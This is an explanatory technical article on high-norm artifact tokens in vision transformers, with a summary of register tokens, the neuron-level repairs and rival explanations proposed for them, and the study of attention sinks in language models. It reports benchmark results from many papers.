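The high-norm patches had lost much of their local information. The probe's predictions of their position were off by 5.09 on average, against 0.79 for ordinary patches. Yet the high-norm patches were better for classifying the image, by a wide margin on some datasets. A patch of empty sky can't show which model of aircraft is in the picture, so a probe that identifies the model from that patch with 79% accuracy must be using information that came from elsewhere.

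The ImageNet difference is much smaller, at 3.2 points. Ordinary patches evidently carry a good deal of information about the broad subject of an image, such as whether it contains a dog or a boat. The high-norm patches have a larger advantage when the task depends on fine detail.

From this, Darcet and colleagues inferred that large models, after enough training, learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them as storage. A patch of sky surrounded by more sky adds almost nothing, so the model can overwrite it with little loss and keep information about the whole image there for other tokens to fetch through attention. They saw a problem only in where the model stored this information, because overwriting a patch destroys local detail that tasks such as segmentation need.

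The probe results fit this storage hypothesis but don't establish it, because the model may never use the information the probes found. The classification probes would also do well on a background patch that had merely copied the class token, whether or not any later layer read it. The hypothesis also predicts that the model should stop overwriting patches once it has a better place to keep global information, a prediction the probes could not test.

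### Extra tokens that the model throws away

The fix was to provide that place. Before the first layer, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, which they called registers after the small storage slots in a computer's processor. The steps are:

1. The model cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, as usual.
2. It adds the register tokens to the sequence. Their starting values are learned in training and are the same for every image.
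3. All layers process patches, class token and registers together, so any token can read from a register or send information to it.
4. At the output, the model discards the registers and keeps only the class token and the patches, both in training and in use.

Adding four registers to a sequence of 256 image patches and a class token lengthens it from 257 tokens to 261 and increases computation by less than 2%. Sixteen registers increase computation by up to 6%.

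Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues had already used the same mechanism in *Memory Transformer* (2020), putting learned memory tokens at the start of a text for German-to-English translation. They had not seen any odd tokens, but reasoned that a transformer blurs information about the whole sentence because it has to store it in the same vectors as information about single words. Ten memory tokens raised the BLEU score of a six-layer model from 24.65 to 25.07, and twenty raised it to 25.58.

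Burtsev and colleagues also removed the memory tokens from a trained model, a test that Darcet and colleagues did not report, and the score fell from 25.58 to 3.87. They took this as a sign that the model relies on its memory. But a model trained with ten memory tokens scored 7.87 when given thirty, lower than the 11.75 it scored with none. Adding tokens doesn't remove stored information, so at least part of the damage must come from running the model with a different number of tokens than it was trained with.

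Others had used extra learnable tokens in vision transformers before 2023. *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory* (2022) added memory tokens when adapting a trained model to a new task and found little benefit beyond ten of them. According to Darcet and colleagues, such tokens did not transfer well between tasks. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) treats memory tokens and registers as one mechanism with separate histories.

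Darcet and colleagues gave a reason for using extra learnable tokens, an existing technique, in vision models. In their account, the transformers were already using background patches for internal computation, and registers only moved that computation to tokens where it did no harm.

### Training with and without registers

They retrained all three kinds of model with and without registers, using DINOv2 at size Large and the other two at size Base. The high-norm patches disappeared in every model trained with registers. They then froze the models and compared their outputs on four tasks, including segmentation on ADE20k, scored by overlap with the correct regions, and depth estimation on NYUd.

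| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | NYUd error (lower is better) | LOST on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |

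Object discovery, the task that had exposed the problem, improved most, by 20.1 points for DINOv2 and 15.4 for DeiT-III. This task is especially sensitive to a few misleading patches. DINOv2 with registers still scored below the original DINO's 61.9. On the other tasks, DINOv2 improved modestly and DeiT-III hardly at all.

Adding registers to OpenCLIP removed its high-norm patches, but LOST then performed slightly worse. Darcet and colleagues looked for the reason in LOST's input, which for OpenCLIP was the value vectors from the attention calculation, not the model's output. In the model without registers, the high-norm patches were plainly visible in the queries and keys but not in the values. The matrix that produces the values seems to filter them out, so LOST had never been exposed to the problem that registers removed. A high-norm vector in the residual stream therefore does not necessarily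 disturb everything computed from it.

More detailed measurements support the idea that the registers took over the role of the high-norm patches. In DINOv2 with registers, the patches no longer had outlying norms, but some of the registers did. On the aircraft dataset, a probe on a high-norm patch of a model without registers was right 73.3% of the time, and a probe on the register of a model with one register was right 71.1% of the time. Ordinary patches changed little, with position accuracy of 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with them. The better segmentation therefore probably comes from the small share of patches that the model no longer overwrites.

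The register result is stronger evidence for the storage hypothesis than the probes alone, because it comes from testing a prediction by changing the architecture. But it doesn't show that the stored information matters to the model's answers. Testing that would require altering the registers' contents in a trained model and measuring how its answers change.

### One register is enough to remove the spots

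Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots and brought most of the improvement on segmentation and depth. Those tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving as registers were added. The team used four registers in all their other experiments, and most later vision models adopted that number.

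Accuracy keeps rising when more registers are added after the spots have gone, which suggests that registers do more than replace the stray patches. The extra registers may give the model more room to work. The attention maps of individual registers are consistent with this. Each register attends to a wide area, as the class token does, but the registers differ from one another even though nothing in the training required them to specialize. In one model, a register focused on the borders of the image.

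"Vision Transformers Need Registers" does not fully determine which parts of training produce high-norm patches, although the training method, model size and training length all seemed to matter. It leaves for later work the questions of why OpenCLIP's value matrix filters out the outliers and why register norms cluster around a few distinct levels when the norms of the original outliers did not.

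Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, had no spots. Darcet and colleagues suggested that this is because their training objective applies only to individual patches and doesn't require a summary of the image. Later researchers traced the high-norm vectors to particular neurons and dealt with them without retraining, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) repeated the tests on more architectures.

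### Which vision models now use registers

Meta, where much of the original work took place, adopted registers for its next model. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a vision transformer with four registers and 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many parameters as the largest DINOv2. To check whether registers were still necessary, they trained versions of the model for 150,000 steps, compared with a million in the full first phase. High-norm patches appeared in the sky and other empty areas in the version without registers, but not in the version with four.

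They also tried two alternatives from research on attention sinks in language models. One adds a learned key and value to each attention block, so that a head can attend to something outside the image, but this left some high-norm patches in place. The other adds a learned vector to the block's output, which removed the clear outliers but raised patch norms in general.

| Version of DINOv3 after 150,000 steps | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap |
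|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Learned key and value | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Learned vector added to the output | 86.3 | 52.2 |

Siméoni and colleagues chose registers because they gave the best performance. Registers did best on ImageNet, but by only 0.2 points, and on segmentation the model with no remedy was ahead by the same amount. Registers removed the high norms but gave no clear benefit on segmentation, the task that the stray patches were supposed to harm. The runs were short, so a benefit might have appeared with longer training. The team did not test other numbers of registers because each run at this size takes so much compute.

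Patch norms stayed stable throughout the longer run, but after about 200,000 steps segmentation worsened while ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Patches came to resemble unrelated patches elsewhere in the image, and all of them drifted towards the class token. Registers did not prevent this. Siméoni and colleagues corrected it with Gram anchoring, an additional training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. They also found a few coordinates with extremely large values in every patch, similar to the massive activations in language models.

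Not all recent vision transformers use registers. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) include four in every size of *ViT-5*, their attempt to modernize the standard vision transformer. They note that the image encoders of two widely used systems, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, still follow essentially the original design. *Growing to See* (2026) trained a Large model with DINOv3's public ImageNet recipe, which has registers switched off.

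In the ViT-5 experiments, adding plain registers lowered the Large model's ImageNet accuracy from 84.61% to 84.37%, and the two smaller sizes lost about 0.1 points each. ViT-5 uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each patch's query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's position in the image. Plain registers are not rotated, so they match patches in some places better than in others, which skews the attention. Giving the registers their own rotations raised the Large model's accuracy to 84.86%, slightly above the version without registers. Most of the models in the 2023 experiments were older designs without rotary embeddings, so registers may need adjusting in newer models.

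### From discarded tokens to useful output

Several teams have since stopped discarding the registers. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from a set of photos or video frames, using 16 registers per frame. The model alternates between attention within each frame and attention across all frames, which takes more computation. In a quarter of the cross-frame layers, only the registers take part. They exchange information about the scene, then pass it to the patches of their own frame in the next layer.

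With ten frames of 1,000 patches each, full attention compares about 10,000 tokens with one another, or roughly 100 million pairs. Attention among the registers alone compares 160 tokens, or 25,600 pairs. Replacing full attention with register-only attention in a quarter of the layers caused no measurable loss of quality and saved about 23% of the computation in the main network. Replacing it in all of them cut the computation to 6% of the original, but quality fell considerably. The final registers were also useful as input to models that control robots, although no training objective specified what they should store.

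*Driving on Registers* (2026) uses the same idea for self-driving cars. It adds new registers for each camera to an existing vision transformer, fine-tunes the model, and passes only those registers to the parts that plan the route, which keeps their input small.

*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) tested how well a probe could recover an image's appearance from the average of its patches, with and without the registers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, adding the registers raised the score for the image's average colour and brightness from 0.735 to 0.820, but the score for a small thumbnail of the image rose only from 0.211 to 0.228. Much of what registers add about appearance is therefore coarse, though these probes did not test for information about the objects in the scene.

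### Beyond ordinary vision transformers

High-norm patches also occur in networks without attention. In *Mamba-R*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined Vision Mamba, which reads the patches in order and carries a running state from one to the next. They found the same high-norm patches in background areas, and the problem was worse than in transformers. The average norm of the outliers passed 4,000 by layer 23, compared with less than 100 in the early layers, and even the smallest model had them. A classifier that used only the 5% of patches with the highest norms reached 81.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% from averaging all of them.

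Vision Mamba also develops high-norm patches, though it has no softmax weights that must sum to one, so that constraint can't be their general cause. Their presence in both Vision Mamba and vision transformers fits the storage hypothesis better, since any network that has to summarize an image needs somewhere to put the summary.

Because the model processes the patches in sequence, the team spread 12 registers evenly among them and used the registers' outputs for the final prediction. ImageNet accuracy at the Base size rose from 81.8% to 82.9%, and the team trained a model with 341 million parameters, where earlier models of this kind had stopped at about 90 million. A multi-stage training schedule also improved the results, so registers may not account for the whole gain.

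Diffusion transformers generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) found no high-norm patches in these models, so by the 2023 reasoning registers should not have helped. Yet in a Base-size model that works directly on pixels, they improved FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 7.39 to 5.30 (lower is better). The gain was smaller, from 10.40 to 9.40, in models that work on a compressed version of the image. In a model that works on DINOv2 features, registers worsened FID from 6.58 to 7.48.

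The best register setup also differs from that of vision transformers. The pixel model did best with 32 registers added after the first four layers. With registers in every layer, it did no better than with none. *JVT* (2026), a video generator that also works on pixels, likewise adds its registers partway through the network and drops them at the end.

Once the diffusion models had registers, some of those registers became high-norm tokens, although no patch had been one before. Starodubcev and colleagues trained probes to predict the subject of an image from the registers. Accuracy was about 90% for some registers, about 40% for others, and about 2% for those with the highest norms. In DINOv2, the high-norm tokens held global information, but here the highest-norm registers held almost none, and lower-norm registers stored it instead. Darcet and colleagues had found high norm and global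 information together and explained them as one behaviour, but at least in these models they are separate.

Starodubcev and colleagues think diffusion models benefit from having a few very high-norm vectors but can't turn patches into them, because the training objective applies to every output patch. It doesn't apply to registers. A similar explanation has been suggested for masked autoencoders, which also have to account for individual patches and also have no high-norm patches. DINOv2 is harder to explain this way because it has high-norm patches even though its training includes an objective for individual patches as well as one for the whole image. The patch objective applies only to patches hidden during training, which may leave the model free to overwrite the others, but none of these experiments tested that.

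## Later tests of registers: the neurons responsible and the models that do not fit

Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm patches by training new models, which left open what produced the high-norm vectors in the old ones. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced these vectors to a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They could then move or remove the vectors in a trained model and measure the effect on its outputs.

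### Fewer than ten neurons

A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside a feed-forward block, after the non-linear function. When the block shrinks the vector again, each neuron multiplies its own learned vector by its activation and adds the result to the token's residual stream. If the learned vector has length 3, an activation of 0.1 adds almost nothing, but an activation of 30 adds a vector of length 90. The direction is the same for every token and every image.

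Jiang and colleagues worked mainly on a Base-size OpenCLIP model, ViT-B/16. They ran 1,000 ImageNet photos through it and recorded the length of the longest patch vector after every attention and feed-forward block. The length jumped after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Just after that, the class token started to concentrate its attention on single patches, so the long vectors came before the bright spots in the attention maps.

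They then compared the activations in layer 6 at the longest patch with those at a random ordinary patch. At the longest patch, most neurons were close to zero and fewer than ten were consistently very active. Maps of individual neurons showed activity at all the high-norm patches of an image and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons, and they find them with a simple search:

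1. Run a set of images through the model and mark every patch whose vector is longer than a cutoff (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For every neuron up to a chosen layer, average the activation over the marked patches of each image, and then over all images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.

For OpenCLIP, the search stops at layer 5 because neurons in that layer and earlier ones drive those in layer 6. In DINOv2 Large, the jump comes at layer 17, and a few neurons (fewer than 25) again dominate.

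The search finds neurons that are active where the high-norm vectors are, but this doesn't prove that the neurons produce them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by editing the activations while the model was processing an image. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero at all other patches. The chosen patch became high-norm and drew the class token's attention, while the other patches kept normal norms. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

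Two controls did not move anything. One edited the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, and the other gave random neurons the large activations of the register neurons. A large activation is therefore not enough by itself. The learned vectors of the register neurons also matter, and they have unusually large values in the same few coordinates.

### A register added after training

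If the high-norm vector can be moved to any patch, it can also be moved to a token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues appended one extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the register neurons' activity there. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the extra token had the high norm instead. They call this token a test-time register because it needs no training.

They compared it with registers learned in training, using the publicly released Large DINOv2 models. No OpenCLIP model with trained registers was available.

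| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | NYUd error (lower is better) | LOST on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 30.9 |

The edited DINOv2 matched the retrained one on segmentation and depth. On object discovery, it gained 21.6 points and came within 2.4 points of the retrained model. These gains must come from clearing the patches, because nothing else about the model changed. The retrained model keeps a small lead on ImageNet, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this may be due to chance, since the model comes from a separate training run. OpenCLIP gained almost nothing on object discovery, as in the 2023 experiments.

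One test-time register was enough. Spreading the activity over five registers changed their contribution to the last attention layer very little (cosine similarity of 0.985 with the one-register version). The starting value of the extra token made no difference.

The edit also works on the image encoders of larger systems. With a test-time register in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2 and the attention maps became easier to read. *YARD* (2026) describes a different use. Because a register keeps the gist of an image but loses the local detail, a system can use it as a deliberately poor view of the image and check its answers against that view to reduce invented details.

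Jiang and colleagues also moved the high-norm vectors onto patches they wanted to erase. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces, can misclassify a photo of an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. The written word caused misclassification in 50.5% of about 1,000 such photos. Moving the high-norm vectors onto the text cut that to 7.5%, almost the same as painting over the text in the image (7.6%). The 2023 probes had found little local information in high-norm patches. This experiment is more direct evidence that a patch loses its content when it becomes an outlier, because the model itself stopped responding to what was in the patch.

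Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activity elsewhere, reduced OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. In zero-shot classification, the model compares the image with the names of the categories, without a trained classifier. Accuracy did not fall when the same activity was placed in an extra token. The model therefore needs the activity, but not at any particular place in the image.

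### The replication

Jiang and colleagues studied two models closely. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the 2023 tests on a wider range of publicly available models of many sizes. DINOv2 was the only family with a public version that had registers, so they could test registers as a remedy only on that family.

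Registers cleaned the attention maps, and ImageNet accuracy rose at all four model sizes, from 81.15% to 81.65% for Small, 84.33% to 84.71% for Base, 86.12% to 86.80% for Large and 86.90% to 87.29% for giant. But the Small and Base models had no high-norm outliers even without registers, and they gained about as much as the others. So at least part of the ImageNet gain probably does not come from removing outliers. This fits the test-time edit, which removed the outliers and left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

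Model size was a poor predictor of outliers. The smallest DeiT-III model had them, and OpenCLIP had at least as many at size Base as at size Huge. In every standard vision transformer the team examined that had clear outliers, the outliers were mostly in patches that resembled their neighbours.

The team also repeated the classification probes, defining the high-norm patches of each model as the longest 2%.

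| Model | Class token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 81.56 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 75.77 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 81.08 | 69.18 | 78.96 |
| DINOv2 Small | 74.81 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| Swin Small | 82.01 | 74.12 | 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.89 | 69.29 | 63.54 |

High-norm patches were better for classification by 10 to 18 points in the first three models, much more than the 3.2 points Darcet and colleagues had measured on ImageNet. The difference nearly vanishes in DINOv2 Small, which serves as a control. Every model has a highest-norm 2% of patches, but in DINOv2 Small they aren't real outliers.

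Swin and PVT behave differently. Both are hierarchical transformers, which start with many small patches and merge them into fewer, larger ones. Swin also limits each head to a small window of the image. Its high-norm tokens cover coherent regions instead of scattered background patches, and they were slightly better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels, the reverse of the usual result. In PVT, a probe predicted the position of high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy, against 37.84% for ordinary tokens, but the high-norm tokens were worse for classification. The perfect score may arise because PVT mixes neighbouring patches with small convolutions in every layer, which preserves position well, or because its high-norm tokens appear in the same few places in every image. Either way, the idea that high-norm tokens store global information does not carry over to PVT.

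### Bright spots without long vectors

Baxevanakis and colleagues also objected that the 2023 work used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. The terms are nearly equivalent in the giant DINOv2, but in the Large one the team found patches that drew a great deal of the class token's attention without having unusually long vectors at the output.

Some of this disagreement may come from where they measured. They took vector lengths from the last layer's output, but the attention in that layer operates on the layer's input. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the longest vectors in the Large DINOv2 shrink in the last layer, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. A patch could be a true outlier in the last layer's input and look ordinary in its output.

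The point of measurement may also explain why *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that the odd patches' vectors are longer than their neighbours' in DINOv2 but generally shorter in CLIP and OpenCLIP. For CLIP, the paper's basic method uses the value vectors of the last attention layer. In the Base OpenCLIP, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the same patches had short queries, keys and values in the last layer but long vectors in the final output. The two groups were probably looking at the same patches at different stages. Searching for outliers with a single length cutoff at a single layer will miss some of them.

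### Repairs that change the weights

The test-time register does not change a model's weights. Other groups repaired existing models with a little more training and offered an explanation of the cause with each repair.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured the direction of the high-norm patch vectors in the giant DINOv2 model. Across 500 photos, these defective vectors had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for normal ones. Within an image, their directions differed by an average of only 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for patches in general. The average defective vectors of different images were only 5.5 degrees apart. If the direction hardly depends on the image, the weights alone should be enough to predict it.

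Their prediction starts from a fact about matrices. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and if you multiply a vector by it again and again, the vector turns towards the direction that grows fastest. A component that grows by half in each layer is 58 times as large after ten layers. Wang and colleagues approximated each transformer layer by a single matrix $E$, by considering one token alone (so that its attention weight on itself is always 1) and fitting a linear function to the feed-forward block. They then multiplied the matrices of all layers up to layer $i$:

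$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

The output direction that $G_i$ amplifies most (its leading left singular vector) closely matched the measured direction of the defective patches after layer 20. These patches are called singular defects. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the same kind of prediction to high-norm tokens in language models.

This fits well with the register neurons, which add the same few learned vectors wherever they are active. But it doesn't explain why the growth starts at a patch of sky rather than a patch of the dog in front of it, since every patch passes through the same weights.

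Wang and colleagues also concluded that the defective patches contain essentially no information about the image, but their own measurements don't support that. Two vectors of length 434 that point 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length about 42, which is not much shorter than an ordinary patch vector. A difference that large can hold plenty of information, and the linear probes did find some.

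Their repair fine-tunes the model on 30,000 unlabelled ImageNet images, which took about six hours on one GPU. It pulls each defective patch towards a weighted average of its neighbours and adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices in the ten layers before the first defective layer. Segmentation on ADE20k rose from 48.83 to 51.11, above the 49.03 of the model trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.53% to 86.29%, and depth estimation improved with simple prediction heads but not with the most elaborate one. This is a very good result for six hours of training, but the method makes neighbouring patches similar by design, which probably helps segmentation whether or not the outliers were the problem.

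*Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) attributes the artifacts to the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each patch's position. Its method fits a small network to each image to separate the clean features from the artifacts, then trains a denoiser to do the same for new images in one pass. The method relies on the artifacts staying in the same place when the image content moves.

Chen and colleagues tested that assumption and found that it holds for DINOv2 but not for the CLIP models. Their own method, PH-Reg, makes a weaker assumption, which is that artifacts do not move along with the content. It works as follows:

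1. Make two copies of a trained model. Freeze one, the teacher, and add 16 registers to the other, the student.
2. Show the teacher ten versions of an image, nine of them shifted or mirrored at random.
3. Move the resulting patch vectors back to their original places and average them. The content lines up and the artifacts average out.
4. Train the student to reproduce the averaged vectors from the plain image, changing only the registers, the patch and position embeddings and the last attention layer.

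On ADE20k, PH-Reg raised OpenCLIP's score from 37.68 to 39.32, while the 2024 denoiser lowered it to 36.69. On DINOv2, the two methods scored similarly, at 48.66 and 48.86, up from 47.82. When Chen and colleagues let the student change its positional embeddings, it matched the targets better, but the benefit shrank as they added registers. They took this to suggest that position alone can't explain the artifacts.

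### Rival explanations from 2026

A more radical objection is that high-norm vectors are a late symptom of a problem registers don't fix. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each patch with the class token by cosine similarity and checked whether the best-matching patch lay inside the box around the object. It did in 68.4% of images for ResNet, a convolutional network, but in only 42.7% for a vision transformer trained on labels. Adding registers to the transformer removed the high norms, but the score was 41.5%. With registers, OpenCLIP's score also fell, from 39.8% to 37.6%.

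They call the cause lazy aggregation. The training objective requires only a correct description of the whole image, and most patches in a typical photo are background. Global attention lets information about the object spread into those patches, and the class token can collect it from there. The score was low from the start of training and stayed low, whereas high-norm patches in DINOv2 appeared only about a third of the way through.

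A further test covered the patches most similar to the class token and ran the image through the model again. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half of the patches covered, and at best it rose by 1.2 points. Covering the least similar patches instead cut accuracy drastically. The most similar patches evidently contributed little of the original evidence.

Two design changes increased the score, as the explanation predicts. Larger patches, which leave fewer background tokens, raised it from 44% to 52%, and restricting all layers of a small model to local windows raised it from 50.1% to 59.8%. But accuracy fell by 7 and 8.4 points respectively, so the comparison is confounded by the models being worse in general.

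The proposed remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes only how the model builds the class token. For each coordinate of the vector, it averages only the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter, which tend to be patches of the object. The score for label-trained models rose to 55.1%, and the high norms disappeared without registers. Segmentation with CLIP on VOC improved from 49.0 to 75.0.

Changing only the summary removes the high norms, which supports Shi and colleagues because it suggests that the pressure to summarize the image creates them. But their score measures something broader than the original problem. The first DINO has clean maps and no high-norm patches, yet it scores only 45.3%. A model can evidently have the background bias without developing high-norm patches, so lazy aggregation can't fully explain them.

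Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, proposed that outliers are a sink for texture. They trained sparse autoencoders, which express a vector as a sum of a few learned features that are easier to interpret, on registers and on high-norm patches. The register features seemed to represent objects and concepts, and the patch features seemed to represent background and texture. Removing the five strongest register features reduced the similarity between the original and edited representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the five strongest patch features.

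This is weak evidence about outliers, because the experiments used layer 8 of the Small DINOv2, a model in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found none. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms, matching the share of outliers in the giant model, so they probably studied ordinary patches with slightly larger norms. That would explain why removing those patches' features did nothing. Removing the five weakest register features did almost as much damage as removing the strongest (47.05%), so the damage can't have depended on what the features meant.

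### Storage or a fixed target for attention

OpenCLIP lost accuracy when Jiang and colleagues silenced its register neurons, which is consistent with the storage hypothesis, but another of their experiments casts doubt on that explanation. They kept the register neurons at zero, and no high-norm token remained anywhere in the model. They then gave each attention head an extra key-value pair to attend to, which was the average over 1,000 images of the key and value vectors that the test-time register had produced in that head. Accuracy returned to its original 71.3%.

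The averaged pair is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any particular one. At least for this task, the heads needed only a fixed target for their attention and the constant vector that comes with it. The reason may be that softmax weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the high-norm token and spreads the other 20% over the remaining patches. If the target disappears, softmax divides all the attention among those patches, and their contribution becomes five times as large, which the later layers did not encounter in training.

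As the storage hypothesis claimed, the overwritten patches carry information about the whole image, and an extra token can take over their role. Whether the model ever reads that information back is much less clear. Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to the input of an ImageNet classifier that already used the class token and the average patch. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.16 points, so the registers seem to hold little that the class token lacks.

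Varma and colleagues report one result that is hard to explain if registers work only as constants. In the Small DINOv2 with four registers, replacing one register with an average value hardly changed the model's representations, but replacing two cut their similarity to the originals by about 0.5. However, they measured similarity, not accuracy, and a representation can change a great deal without making the model's answers worse.

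ImageNet accuracy is also a lenient test. The probes found the most global information on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as identifying an aircraft's model, and Jiang and colleagues did not report the constant-pair experiment on such a task. They ran it on one Base-size OpenCLIP model, so the larger DINOv2 models may use the information they store.

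## Attention sinks: why language models attend to the first token, and the remedies

Jiang and colleagues restored the accuracy of an OpenCLIP model by giving its heads a fixed target to attend to. Language models develop such a target on their own during training, usually the first token of the text. Researchers discovered how much the models rely on it when they tried to save memory.

### Deleting the first token from the cache

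As a language model generates text, its cache of keys and values grows with every new token. The obvious way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens. With a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158. With the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40, about as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

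The failure began as soon as the text outgrew the cache and the first tokens dropped out. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences. In all but the two lowest layers, the heads gave the first token a very large share of their attention. Replacing all four opening tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

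Deleting a sink token redistributes its attention weight to the remaining tokens, which may also be why OpenCLIP lost accuracy without its high-norm token. If a head gives the first token a logit of 6 and nine other tokens a logit of 0, each of the nine gets 0.24% of the weight. Without the first token, each gets 11.1%, or 46 times as much. If the sink's value vector was close to zero, the head output almost nothing before the deletion, and now it outputs the full average of nine irrelevant values.

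How badly a model failed varied a great deal. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of long books, with different numbers of initial tokens in a cache of fixed size:

| Model | No initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
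| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2 needed four initial tokens to recover fully, while one was enough for the others. Xiao and colleagues suspected this came from how Meta prepared the training text. Meta put a special start token at the beginning of each paragraph before cutting the text into training samples, so most samples began with a more or less random token.

StreamingLLM always keeps the first four tokens along with a moving window of recent ones. It renumbers positions so that these sinks come just before the window instead of thousands of tokens earlier. Perplexity then stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and generation was up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window for every new token. The model still cannot use any other token that has left the window. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the same collapse in models with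 a moving window and fixes it in the same way, by keeping the first four tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to use a single sink if every training text began with the same learned token. They trained language models of 160 million parameters with and without this token. With only the learned token and recent text in the cache, the model trained with it reached a perplexity of 18.01. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and recent text, and 18.05 with two. The models scored similarly on seven standard benchmarks. Training with the learned token concentrated the model's dependence on that token and made the dependence much stronger. When the cache held no initial tokens, perplexity rose to 1,235 for the model trained with the learned token and to 27.87 for the ordinary model.

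Researchers had already seen something similar in BERT, an older language model from Google. Its heads attended heavily to full stops and to the marker that separates sentences, and the researchers argued that a head does this when it has nothing to contribute. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao's later account of the discovery of attention sinks, mentions this work.

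### Measuring how common sinks are

A few attention maps can't show how widespread sinks are in a model with thousands of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the measure that most later work uses, the sink ratio. For each head, they average the weight that all $T$ tokens of a text give to the first token, and they count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3:

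$$\text{sink ratio} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{(l,h)}_{i,1} > 0.3\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each, and $A^{(l,h)}_{i,1}$ the weight that token $i$ gives to the first token in head $h$ of layer $l$. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a head spread its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the average weight on the first token would be only 0.07. Gu and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.3 as a practical choice. Other researchers use stricter thresholds, so sink ratios from different papers are often not comparable.

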